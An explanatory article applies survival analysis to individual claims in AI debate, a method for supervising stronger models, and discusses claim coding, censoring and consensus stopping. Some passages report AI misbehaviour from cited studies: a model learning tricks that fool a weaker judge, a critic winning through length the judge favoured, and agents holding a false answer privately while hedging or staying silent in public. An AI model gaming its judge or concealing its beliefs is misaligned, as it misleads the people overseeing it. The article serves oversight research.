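# Survival analysis of individual claims across rounds of AI debate

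## AI debate, claims and time-to-event data

In AI debate, two or more AI models argue about a question over several rounds, often before a judge who decides between them. Researchers study it mainly as a way for people or weaker models to supervise systems that know more than they do. The models make many claims, which are self-contained statements that can be true or false. Some claims last to the end, while others drop out earlier because the debater who made them gives them up, a judge or a stated check refutes them, or everyone stops mentioning them.

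Survival analysis is the statistical study of the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a firm's bankruptcy. When it is applied to debate, each claim takes the place of a patient, and time is measured in rounds. Every debater speaks in each round. The event is the loss of the claim, which happens when the debaters no longer maintain it. An analyst can then compare how long different kinds of claims last. The most important comparison is between true and false claims, because the case for debate rests on the idea that false claims are hard to maintain under attack.

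### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People can often check an answer they could not have produced, but some flaws are too subtle for them to find. A second AI system could point these out. Its criticism may itself be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues from there. In the simplest version, two models receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

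The proposal's central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches or the weather in February, they follow one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. The hope is that strong opponents will pick the path that matters. A debater who switches to a new answer partway through, such as Hawaii, loses. A debater can also win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive human debaters are penalized for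 leaving any argument unanswered.

A mathematical example shows how debate can expose a false claim over many rounds. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are up to one million. She must also give a count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half, and at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about twenty halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Arguments of this kind led Irving and colleagues to an analogy with complexity theory. Under ideal play, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time.

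Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, it sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time if the lying player had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could adapt its claim during the game. At least in this small game, a debater who can swap one false claim for another is harder to beat, which is a reason to track claims that disappear without comment.

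Later tests with language models have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people and several AI models judge disputes about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong. On factual claims about COVID-19, human judges were 70.1% accurate after debate and 60.0% accurate after consultancy.

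### Adversarial debate and multi-agent debate

"Debate" also refers to a method without opposing sides. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the same problem to several copies of a language model. Each copy answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own. The copies repeated this process and usually came to agree. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 77% for a single model to 85% for three models over two rounds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish debate before a judge from round-robin discussion, which often ends in a vote.

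The difference affects how claims are lost. In adversarial debate each side has a reason to defend its claims, and the rules may reinforce it. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that matched its assigned position, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreement. Under such rules, debaters should rarely concede openly, even when a claim is weak. In multi-agent debate the purpose is to agree, and a model loses nothing by conceding. Du and colleagues found their models fairly "agreeable", and noticed that facts the models were uncertain about tended to drop out of the answers as the discussion went on. Surviving five rounds against an opponent is therefore a different test from surviving five rounds among models looking for consensus.

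### What a verdict leaves out

Most studies score a debate by which side won or whether the final answer was right. These measures work for testing whether debate helps a judge, but they give little information about individual claims.

A worked example from Du and colleagues shows what an accuracy score for the final answer leaves out. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One model correctly gets 595 gems and keeps that answer. The other starts with 40 rubies and a total of 225. In its second answer it accepts the correct figure of 140 rubies but introduces a new error, 245 emeralds, and reaches 560. In its third answer it agrees on 595. The score records one success but omits the false claim about rubies, which the model dropped after the first exchange, and the false claim about emeralds, which it made in its second answer and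 dropped in its third.

A further difficulty with adversarial verdicts is that a single refuted point can decide the game. A side may lose with nine sound claims and one bad one, and the winner may have made false claims that nobody challenged. Sometimes the judge does not rule on the supporting claims at all. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to solve mathematics problems while a second copy criticised its solutions before a weaker judge. The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Debate made it harder for the model to learn tricks that fooled the judge. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because it wrote at length and the judge favoured long text. Treating those verdicts as a record of refuted claims would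 have counted many sound claims as refuted.

Debates with equal scores can also differ greatly in how many claims are overturned. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates, the judges performed about as well, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. These scores are compatible with rebuttals that overturned many claims with no bearing on the verdict, or with rebuttals that overturned hardly any claims.

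Counting the claims that remain at the end of a debate doesn't show when the others were lost. Two hypothetical debates could each open with ten claims and end three rounds later with four, but one might lose six claims in round 1 and none after that, while the other loses two in every round. The first pattern might come from early removal of weak or repetitive claims, and the second from gradual attrition. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, raise the same objection to tests that report only whether an AI agent succeeded in the end, since such tests obscure when the failures began.

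### Hazard, survival function and censoring

Alice's claim that the passport will not arrive in time illustrates the basic terms. In an invented, longer version of the debate, she makes the claim in her opening statement and four rounds follow. In round 1, Bob mentions the expedited service, and Alice answers that the flight leaves in ten days. In round 2, Bob doubts the date, and she produces the booking. In round 3, she rephrases the claim while the argument moves to beaches. In round 4, Bob finds an office that issues same-day passports, and Alice concedes.

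The claim was at risk in each of the four rounds, meaning that at the start of each round it had been stated, had not yet been lost, and could be lost in that round. Its lifetime T is the number of the round in which it was lost, so here T = 4.

The hazard is the probability of loss in a given round among claims that are still at risk in that round:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The vertical bar means "given that". A claim lost in round 1 plays no part in the hazard for round 2. The survival function is the probability that a claim lasts beyond round t. To do so it has to get through every round up to that point, so the chances of getting through each one multiply:

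S(t) = P(T > t) = ∏(1 − h(u)), with the product taken over rounds u = 1 to t

*Reduction techniques for survival analysis* gives both formulas for discrete time and notes that methods of this type are particularly useful when event times are discrete by nature. Debate rounds are discrete, so the hazard in each round is an ordinary probability, whereas in continuous time it is a rate that can exceed 1.

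As an illustration, suppose that the hazards in three successive rounds are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and that 1,000 claims enter the first.

| Round | Hazard | Claims at risk | Claims lost | Survival function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 800 | 160 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 640 | 64 | 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.576 |

Fewer claims can be lost in round 2 than in round 1 even when the hazard for each remaining claim is the same. The drop from 160 losses to 64 reflects both a smaller pool and a lower hazard, and the hazard column shows the second effect separately. The hazards also distinguish the two ten-claim debates, which both have an S(3) of 0.4. They are 0.6, 0 and 0 in the first debate and 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33 in the second.

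A hazard describes a group of claims, so estimating one requires many histories like that of Alice's claim, which survived three rounds and failed in the fourth.

Suppose the vacation debate had stopped after round 3, with Alice's claim still standing. We would know only that T is greater than 3. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which happens when observation stops before the event, so only a minimum lifetime is known. The textbook chapter *Survival Models* gives the example of a five-year study of how long new employees stay with a firm. For employees who are still there when the study ends, the researcher knows only that they stayed at least five years.

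A claim that survived rounds 1 to 3 but whose outcome in round 4 is unknown is usually counted among the claims at risk in the first three rounds, with no assumption about the fourth. Recording it as lost in round 3 would count a loss that didn't happen. Leaving it out would discard one of the longest-lived claims in the sample and make claims in general look more fragile than they are. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) warn in *Survival prediction models* that excluding or ignoring censored cases can bias predictions.

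Censoring is routine in AI debate. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that almost all the multi-agent systems he reviewed stop after a fixed number of rounds unless something else stops them first. In the prime-counting dispute, four halvings narrow the disagreement over Alice's false total to a stretch of 62,500 numbers, still too many for the judge to check by hand. A debate that ended there would leave her false claim unrefuted only because it had reached the round limit.

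### What evidence exists

Literature searches, repeated in December 2026, found no study that fits a hazard model to individual claims in an AI debate, though one may exist under another description. For now, the evidence comes from three related kinds of work.

Studies that count which facts remain in a discussion are the closest in setting. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke the background to a dispute into short factual statements, divided them among language models and checked which ones still appeared after each of three rounds. In the worst case, 72% of the important facts had disappeared. But the researchers supplied these facts, and the models had no particular reason to attack them. Missing facts had usually dropped out of the discussion without any model refuting them.

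Hazard models exist for whole conversations. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) models the round in which a chatbot under pressure first abandons a correct answer. Bogdanov and colleagues modelled the step at which an agent takes a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one. (They call this act a "claim", but not in the sense of an assertion.) Each conversation or episode counts as one lifetime, so these models don't track how long the individual statements within it survive.

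The third kind of work follows text online. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) applies survival models to conspiracy claims, most of which disappeared within a day. The unit of analysis is the claim, as it would be in a debate. But a post can fade because readers lost interest, even if no opponent answered it.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who checks one model's claim through a series of questions and rejects it at the first failed check. A true claim can fail if the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake. The chance that a true claim is accepted is at least the product of the chances of passing each round, provided that the review allows enough rounds to reach the acceptance threshold. This product has the same form as the survival function. If each round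 carries a 95% chance of success, the product is 0.77 after five rounds and 0.60 after ten. Longer scrutiny catches more false claims but also rejects some true ones, so a falling survival curve does not by itself show that a debate is removing false claims.

*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) comes closest to giving a claim's full life history, by following a single prediction on AITRAP, an online platform where AI agents register claims and challenge one another. On 19 October 2026, an agent registered the prediction that most links between the platform's problem areas would stay attached to one line of work. Three challenges from other agents forced it to rewrite the test for the claim, which went through four versions. The final test came due on 25 October. Only 9 of 79 links fitted the prediction, where at least half were needed, and the agent declared its claim refuted.

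Even this well-documented case is hard to code as a lifetime. The loss looks like a refutation because a stated check decided it, but it also resembles a concession because the claim's own author ran the check. The platform had no status for a refuted claim and its server rejected the label, so the author had to mark the claim as "not submitted". A researcher relying on that field would have missed the event. The starting point is also uncertain, since the claim lasted about six days from its first registration but only 3.4 days from the version of the test that it failed.

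## Deciding when a claim starts and when it is lost

The prediction on AITRAP was hard to code as a lifetime even though the platform had kept its whole history. A debate transcript is harder to code because nobody has marked where each claim begins, which later sentences repeat it, or whether its disappearance means anything. Researchers have to settle these points before they count losses, and different answers can produce different survival curves from the same debates.

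AI debate has no established coding scheme, so any scheme is a proposal for now. Its parts can come from software for taking notes on debates, studies of which facts remain in a discussion, and an experiment that compared models' statements in a group with their private answers.

### Splitting speeches into claims

The first step is to break each speech into separate claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three tests for this step in fact-checking. Entailment requires that every extracted claim be true if the speech is true. Coverage requires that the claims capture all the verifiable information in the speech and leave out the rest. Decontextualization requires that a reader be able to understand each claim without the speech, and that the claim keep its original meaning. To pass this last test, "It won't arrive in time" could be rewritten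 as "Alice's passport will not arrive before the flight to Bali."

The size of the unit affects the count of losses. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 list as many candidate facts as possible, then merge those that overlapped and remove redundant or minor ones. Without merging, one abandoned point could be recorded as two or three losses. Units can also be too large. *Conch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to divide transcripts of human debates into "blocks", short arguments with their reasoning and evidence. Three debate experts reviewed the results and found an average precision of 93.2%. But a speaker can give up one claim in a block and keep the others, so blocks are too coarse for tracking single claims.

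A limit on the number of claims extracted from each speech can also hide some claims. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026), a language model extracted one to four arguments from each debate turn. The average was 3.8 to 3.9, close to the maximum, so the limit probably excluded some claims.

### Recognising a claim in new words

Debaters rarely repeat a claim word for word. A common shortcut is to convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat sentences with similar embeddings as the same claim. Lai compared these similarity scores with human labels for 200 pairs of arguments from English and Chinese debates. The rank correlation was only 0.195, where 1 would mean that the scores and labels ranked the pairs identically. A language model that judged each pair did better, at 0.553.

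One reason for the poor fit, Lai suggests, is that two statements can have nearly the same content even when one rebuts the other. A tracker based only on similarity may therefore count an attack on a claim as a repetition of it.

Entailment is a stricter test. A later statement maintains a claim if the speaker is defending the claim and the claim must be true whenever the statement is true. For example, "The passport takes three weeks and the flight leaves in ten days" passes the test if the speaker is defending the claim that the passport will not arrive in time. Similarity scores can still narrow the search to a few candidates, and a person or a language model then applies the test to those.

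Researchers who design their own debates can avoid much of this work. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, told debaters to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, gave each claim an identifier that stays the same when the claim's author revises it.

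### Starting the clock

A claim's survival time can be measured from when a debater first states it or from when an opponent first challenges it. Starting at the first statement includes every claim and measures how long claims stay in the debate. Starting at the first challenge measures how well claims hold up under attack, which is closer to the central assumption of AI debate, but it excludes claims that nobody attacked and those that debaters abandoned before an attack. If debaters abandon their weakest claims early, the remaining ones will look more durable than claims in general. It is safer to start at the first statement and record the round of the first challenge separately, so that an analyst can compare the hazard before and after the challenge.

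The rules of the debate determine when a claim can first be lost. Prasad and Nguyen's models wrote each round's speeches without seeing the opponent's speech for that round, so an opponent could answer an opening claim only in the next round and could never answer a claim that first appeared in a final speech. A claim should therefore count as at risk starting in the round after a model first states it, and a claim first stated in the last round should never count as at risk.

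Time can be measured by the claim's age or by the debate's round. If a debater first states a claim in round 2 and concedes it in round 5, the claim is lost at an age of three rounds but in the debate's fifth round. Age is the better basis for the lifetime T because it lets us compare claims that have faced the same number of rounds. The debate's round also matters because some rounds leave less room to repeat claims. Lai's debaters had five sentences in most turns but four in closing turns, so more claims might go unmentioned at the end, regardless of their age.

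If an analyst measures time by debate round, each claim has to enter the analysis in the round when it is first made. Counting a claim from round 2 among the survivors of round 1 would treat it as having survived a round before it existed. Claims in the opening statements are the easiest sample to start with, because time since the start of the debate and time since the claim was made are the same for them.

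### Conceded, refuted and dropped

A debater concedes one of its own claims by openly giving it up. A claim is refuted when a judge rules it false or a stated check shows that it is false. Debaters drop a claim when they silently stop mentioning it. An opponent's objection, however strong, does not by itself count as a loss.

An invented debate shows how these definitions work. Alice argues that a town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and Bob disagrees. Her opening statement contains the six claims listed in the table.

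In round 1, Bob quotes the terms of the grant, which pays only half the price, and Alice admits her mistake. Bob agrees that the current buses are old but says newer diesels would solve that. He also disputes her claims about the depot, running costs and breakdowns, and she defends all three. In round 2, the judge checks the depot's electricity contract and rules that the depot can charge only 25 buses. Alice accepts that electric buses cost more to run on hills and limits her claim to flat routes. Nobody mentions breakdowns. In round 3, she returns to breakdowns with new figures. In round 4, she repeats her points about breakdowns and flat routes.

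| Alice's opening claim | Coding | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| A state grant covers the full price of the buses | Conceded in round 1 | T = 1 |
| The depot can charge forty buses overnight | Refuted in round 2 | T = 2 |
| Electric buses cost less to run | Conceded in round 2; a narrower claim starts | T = 2 |
| Passengers prefer quiet buses | Dropped from round 1 | T = 1 |
| Electric buses break down half as often | Still standing, despite one absence | T > 4 |
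| The present buses are over twelve years old | Still standing; accepted by Bob | T > 4 |

Narrowing a claim can change whether it is true. In the running-costs example, "electric buses cost less to run on flat routes" may be true even if "electric buses cost less to run" is false. If both versions counted as one claim, a false claim could survive by being narrowed into a true one, and comparing true and false claims would be meaningless. So when a revision could change whether a claim is true, the original ends and a new, linked claim begins. The original counts as conceded if the author admits the change and as dropped if the author doesn't. Giovannelli and Kent's identifiers would make revisions easy to find, but an analyst would still have to decide which ones changed whether the claim was true.

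The entailment test also settles most cases where a debater merges claims. Suppose Alice had claimed separately that electric buses are cheaper to fuel and cheaper to repair. If she later says that both fuel and repairs cost less, she has maintained both claims. If she says only that total running costs are lower, she has maintained neither, because lower fuel costs could outweigh higher repair costs, or the reverse.

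A claim can also return after a loss. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes LARA, a computer language for checking the arguments behind research claims. LARA classes each claim as justified, defeated, contested or a "gap", meaning that nobody has given a complete argument for it. An objection can defeat a claim, and a reply that defeats the objection can restore it. In a debate, a judge might similarly reverse a ruling after hearing new evidence. The simplest policy is to treat the first loss as the event and record any later return, to show how often losses were temporary. A single round of silence, as with the breakdown claim, is too brief to count as a loss.

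He and Liu also stress that these statuses do not establish whether a claim is true. Refutation in a debate does not establish this either, because judges make mistakes. A comparison of true and false claims therefore needs a source of truth other than the judge's rulings.

### What silence means

The debating term "dropped" can cause confusion here, because debaters often use it for an argument that the opponent has failed to answer, which usually helps the argument. Vancouver Debate's glossary entry *Concede (or “Concession”)* defines a concession as a failure to respond. An unanswered argument generally counts as agreed in the Public Forum format, but not always in World Schools and British Parliamentary debates. NCFCA, an American debating league, advises judges that a team doesn't necessarily lose by ignoring a lesser argument, because speakers have limited time.

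AI debates inherit these conflicting rules. Prasad and Nguyen told their debaters that dropped arguments would count as conceded. But they told the judges to first assess the strength of an unanswered argument as if the opponent hadn't dropped it, and only then consider what the silence meant. A coder who followed the debaters' rule would record concessions that the judges might not recognise.

An author's silence about its own claim is just as ambiguous. The author may have abandoned the claim, run out of space, or decided that the point was already won. In the bus debate, Alice never mentions the age of the buses again because Bob has agreed with her. Coding that silence as a loss would make the least disputed claims look short-lived. Many of these claims would probably be true, so the error could hide a real tendency for true claims to survive longer than false ones.

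Prompts also affect whether a model stays silent about a claim. In one prompt, Rahman and colleagues reminded the model how important it was not to concede and asked it to avoid repeating the same evidence in each round. A model that follows this prompt may stop mentioning even its strongest claims. Rates of concession and dropping are therefore hard to compare across debates with different prompts.

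When a claim disappears, the silence is easier to interpret if a coder records whether an opponent had attacked the claim and whether anyone had accepted it or relied on it. Silence after an unanswered attack is better evidence of abandonment than silence about a point that nobody disputed. Giovannelli and Kent remove the need to interpret silence by requiring each defender to refute a challenge, concede or defer. The adjudicator may leave the dispute unresolved. Requiring a reply changes the debate, however, since debaters may keep defending claims they would otherwise have dropped.

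A definition of loss must also specify which participants have to stop mentioning a claim before it counts as lost. Wan and colleagues measured both whether a fact still appeared anywhere in the discussion and whether each agent still mentioned the facts it had received. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed moral dilemmas and each agent read all the others, the first score for important facts was 0.79 after one round and the second was 0.35. The second score also falls when an agent picks up facts from others, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that agents dropped facts. In a discussion without sides, any participant who asserts a claim can maintain it, but in a debate with opposing sides only the side that made the claim can, because an opponent usually mentions it to attack it.

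### TreeDebater's flow tree

Human debaters track arguments on a sheet of notes called a flow. *Flowing a Debate*, a textbook chapter, recommends one column for each speech, with every reply written beside the argument it answers. Each row then shows the history of one argument, and goes blank where the debaters stopped discussing it.

*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a system that takes part in timed debates. It keeps one "debate flow tree" for each side and updates it after every speech. A new claim becomes a node with the state "proposed". If the opponent attacks the claim, its state changes to "attacked" and the attack becomes a new node underneath. A rebuttal of that attack goes one level further down. When a debater reinforces a claim, the program adds the new arguments to the existing node.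 To find the node that a speaker is referring to, it compares embeddings and accepts the closest match if their similarity is at least 0.8.

This structure holds much of what a survival analysis needs. Each claim has one node, and the tree separates claims that have been attacked from those that haven't. But Wang and colleagues designed it to help a debater choose its next move, so it has no state for conceded, refuted or dropped claims. In the bus debate, the depot claim would stay "attacked" after Alice defended it and after the judge ruled it false. Each node also has a visit count, which rises when a debater reinforces, attacks or rebuts the claim, so a high count could mean that the debater who made the claim kept repeating it or that the opponent kept attacking it.

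A researcher could adapt the tree by adding a round number to every entry, counting repetitions and attacks separately, and recording the kind of loss. They would need to check the matching by hand, because Lai found only a weak link between similarity scores and human judgments.

### Public and private loss

A model can drop a claim in its private answers without saying so in the debate. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having ten AI agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the agents kept arguing for a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer. At the start, 0.2% of these private answers matched the false one.

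When three agents pushed the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message endorsed the false answer 34.3% of the time. In most of the remaining turns, the agent ignored the false answer or hedged. One agent privately said that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, the false answer. In the chat, it only asked why so many others had come across Amsterdam, the true answer.

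A coder working from the transcript would thus have recognised about a third of the turns in which an agent held the false answer. Treating silence or hedging as a sign of change would not have solved the problem, because agents whose private answer was still true were often silent or hedged too. They rejected the false answer in 61.9% of their turns and endorsed it in 2.3%, which leaves about 36% in which they hedged, ignored it or talked about something else. Agents whose private answer was false did the same in about 58% of their turns.

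The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues note that most earlier studies that separated private from public answers found agents that agreed with the group in public but kept their own view in private. Transcripts would then show more losses than actually occurred. Because the direction of the bias can differ between settings, no single correction can work for all of them.

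This experiment tracked answers to one question in an open discussion rather than supporting claims in an adversarial debate, where models may have to defend a side they don't believe. Even so, it means coders can't conclude from the loss of a claim in the transcript that a model has changed its mind. Researchers who want to study changes of mind can question the models privately after each round and code the answers as a separate outcome.

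### Errors in detecting claims

Even a good tracker will sometimes miss a claim that is present. Suppose a tracker finds a claim in 95% of the rounds where the claim appears, and its misses are independent. The probability of finding the claim in all five rounds of a debate is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, so 22.6% of the claims present in every round would look lost at least once.

These misses also inflate the hazard. If debaters drop 5% of claims in a round, the tracker would record almost 10% as lost because, on top of the real losses, it misses 5% of the 95% that remain.

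Requiring two successive absences removes most of these false losses. If each round carries an independent 5% chance of missing a claim, 0.96% of claims present in all five rounds would be falsely recorded as lost. The drop should date from the first of the two absences, since otherwise every dropped claim would appear to last a round too long. Research on retracted citations similarly counts a removal only if it is sustained.

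If a claim is missing only from round 5, the last round, the rule cannot determine whether the debater dropped it or the tracker missed it, because there is no later round to check. Such a claim is right-censored after round 4. Under the same assumptions, 4.75% of the claims that were present throughout would be recorded as missing only from round 5.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a debater who rewords a claim in an unusual way may keep the new wording. Suppose the tracker still misses 5% of present claims overall, but after one miss it has a 50% chance of missing the same claim again. The two-absence rule would then wrongly count about 6% of claims as lost.

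Tracking errors are more serious when their rate differs between groups, because they can create an apparent difference in survival where none exists. Suppose a tracker misses fluent claims 5% of the time and clumsy ones 10% of the time. Under the single-absence rule, 22.6% of the fluent claims and 41% of the clumsy ones would look lost at least once in five rounds, even if every claim was present throughout. Researchers therefore need to check the tracker's accuracy by hand within each group they compare.

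## Claims still standing when the debate ends

Most debates end with some claims that nobody has conceded, refuted or dropped. We know only a minimum lifetime for these claims, and what we can infer about how much longer they would have lasted depends on why the debate stopped. A limit set in advance cuts off strong and weak claims alike, but if a debate stops once the models agree, its length depends on what they have said, often about those same claims.

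The evidence on stopping comes from studies that followed models' answers to whole questions rather than individual claims, and the statistical methods come mostly from medicine.

### A fixed number of rounds

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran every debate for four rounds, a number they chose after a pilot in which accuracy and agreement between the models had largely levelled off by round 4. Because this limit is fixed, when a debate ends does not depend on how its claims are faring. Claims first made in round 1 can be at risk in rounds 2, 3 and 4, and those still standing after round 4 are right-censored.

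Claims made later in the debate are observed for less time, and those first made in round 4 are never at risk. Xu and colleagues had their models speak in turn, so a later speaker could still attack an earlier speaker's final-round claim, but the claim's author had no further turn in which to defend it, concede it or let it drop. Such a claim may still be standing because it is strong or only because it came last.

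Suppose that debaters make 100 new claims in each of four rounds and that the hazard is always 0.2. About 51 of the claims from round 1 survive to the end, along with 64 from round 2, 80 from round 3 and all 100 from round 4. In total, about 295 of the 400 claims, or 74%, are still standing. But the claims from round 4 are never tested, and only about half of those tested for three rounds survive.

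Claims made late in a debate are at risk for fewer rounds, which can badly distort a comparison between groups. If debaters lead with their best-supported claims and fall back on weaker ones, more of the weak claims will be standing at the end because they were made late. Measuring each claim's lifetime from the round in which it was made prevents this, because the claim then counts only in the rounds in which it was at risk.

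Claims made late in a debate are censored at a younger age, so the claims observed at older ages are mostly early ones. If early claims are also stronger, the hazard will seem to fall with age. Analysing claims from each starting round separately would reveal this problem.

### Late entry

When an analyst measures time by debate round, new claims join a group that is already under observation. Statisticians call this late entry or left truncation. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) count a patient as at risk at a given time if observation of the patient has begun and the patient has neither had the event nor been censored. The same conditions work for claims.

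Suppose that 100 opening claims face a hazard of 0.2 in each round. Twenty fall in round 1 and 16 in round 2, which leaves 64. Another 36 claims, first made in round 2, become at risk in round 3. Of the combined 100, 20 fall in that round. The correct estimate of survival beyond round 3 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. An analyst who wrongly counted all 136 claims from the start would get 80/136, or 0.588.

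Late entry can also occur when a log starts partway through a debate. A log that begins in round 3 omits claims that debaters abandoned in round 2. In a simulation by Alligon and colleagues, 42.4% of subjects had their event before observation began and so never appeared in the data, and an analysis that ignored this overestimated survival. *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* describes how to correct for this by counting patients who join a study after diagnosis as at risk only while they are under active follow-up. Likewise, a claim made in round 1 but tracked from round 3 would enter the analysis at its age in round 3.

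That correction assumes that claims entering late have the same hazard as claims of the same age already under observation. A tracker that registers a claim only when an opponent attacks it would break the assumption, since attacked claims are probably more likely to fall.

### Stopping at consensus

Many multi-agent systems stop a debate as soon as the models agree. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the average stopping round under this rule ranged from 1.36 to 1.81, depending on the subject. Among debates that stopped before the final round, accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 94.9% across subjects, so early agreement was a much better sign of a correct answer in some subjects than in others.

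Standard survival estimates require independent censoring. Let C be the last round in which we can observe a claim. Censoring is independent if, for every later round u,

P(T = u | T > t, C = t) = P(T = u | T > t, C > t)

The assumption is that claims whose debates stop after round t would have been lost in later rounds at the same rate as claims whose debates continue. When this assumption fails, the censoring is informative, because the fact that a debate stopped is evidence about how much longer its surviving claims would have lasted.

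Consensus can violate the independent censoring assumption in either direction. Suppose that in the vacation debate Bob accepts Alaska because of Alice's point about the passport. Her claim is still standing when the debate stops, and it would probably have lasted. But Bob's claims about the beaches in Bali are still standing too, and he would have little reason to repeat them if the debate continued. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* describes the same ambiguity in medical trials, where some patients leave because their health is getting worse and others because they have recovered. It also notes that the assumption is untestable, because censoring removes the data needed to check it.

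Consensus also tends to come sooner on easy questions. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated 10,112 questions about cause and effect at three levels of difficulty. They agreed at once on 93% of the questions at the easiest level but disputed about a quarter of those at the hardest. Only 148 debates ended without agreement. Claims still under observation in later rounds therefore come disproportionately from hard questions.

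An invented example shows how this biases an estimate. Half of 200 claims come from easy debates, where the hazard is 0.05 per round, and half come from hard debates, where it is 0.3. If every debate ran for two rounds, about 70% of the claims would survive. If the easy debates instead stop after round 1, 35 of the 200 claims fall in that round, a hazard of 0.175. Only the 70 remaining claims from hard debates enter round 2, where 21 fall, a hazard of 0.3. The estimated survival is then 0.825 × 0.7, or 58%, and the hazard seems to rise although it was constant in both kinds of debate. Estimating survival separately for easy and hard debates would remove this bias, provided that difficulty was the only thing linking when a debate ends to whether its claims survive.

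Some agreements also involve very little argument. In *CRAwDAD*, 22.6% of DeepSeek-R1's replies had 100 characters or fewer, compared with 0.4% for its opponent, Qwen3. If such a short reply ends a debate, it may leave all of the opponent's supporting claims unexamined.

### What happens after the models agree

Keeping debates going is one way to find out what early stopping hides. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Completing Missing Annotation*, using a system that decides whether a passage supports the answer to a search query. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B start with opposite verdicts, relevant and not relevant, and either may change its verdict in any round. Normally the debate stops when they agree, and a case still in dispute after two rounds goes to human annotators.

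Ban and colleagues took 651 cases that had reached consensus in round 1 and continued them to round 5. The pairs of models still agreed on 628 cases in round 2, 626 in rounds 3 and 4, and 625 in round 5, or about 96% throughout. The rate of spurious consensus, in which both models agreed on the wrong verdict, was 5.0% in round 1, 3.9% in round 2 and between 5.0% and 5.1% after that. The researchers concluded that the second round corrected some easy mistakes, while further rounds pushed ambiguous cases towards a wrong verdict of "irrelevant".

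So in this task, stopping early rarely cut off a disagreement that was about to reopen. The result is weaker evidence about individual claims, because a pair that switched together from one verdict to the other would still count as in consensus, and two models can keep the same verdict while replacing every reason for it.

High persistence may also reflect a general reluctance to change answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), the models' final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. When the researchers forced one side to disagree, 76.0% of the other side's replies leaned towards disagreement, up from 25.7% in ordinary debates, but the models still largely kept their answers. A consensus that survives four more rounds among models like these may not have withstood serious scrutiny.

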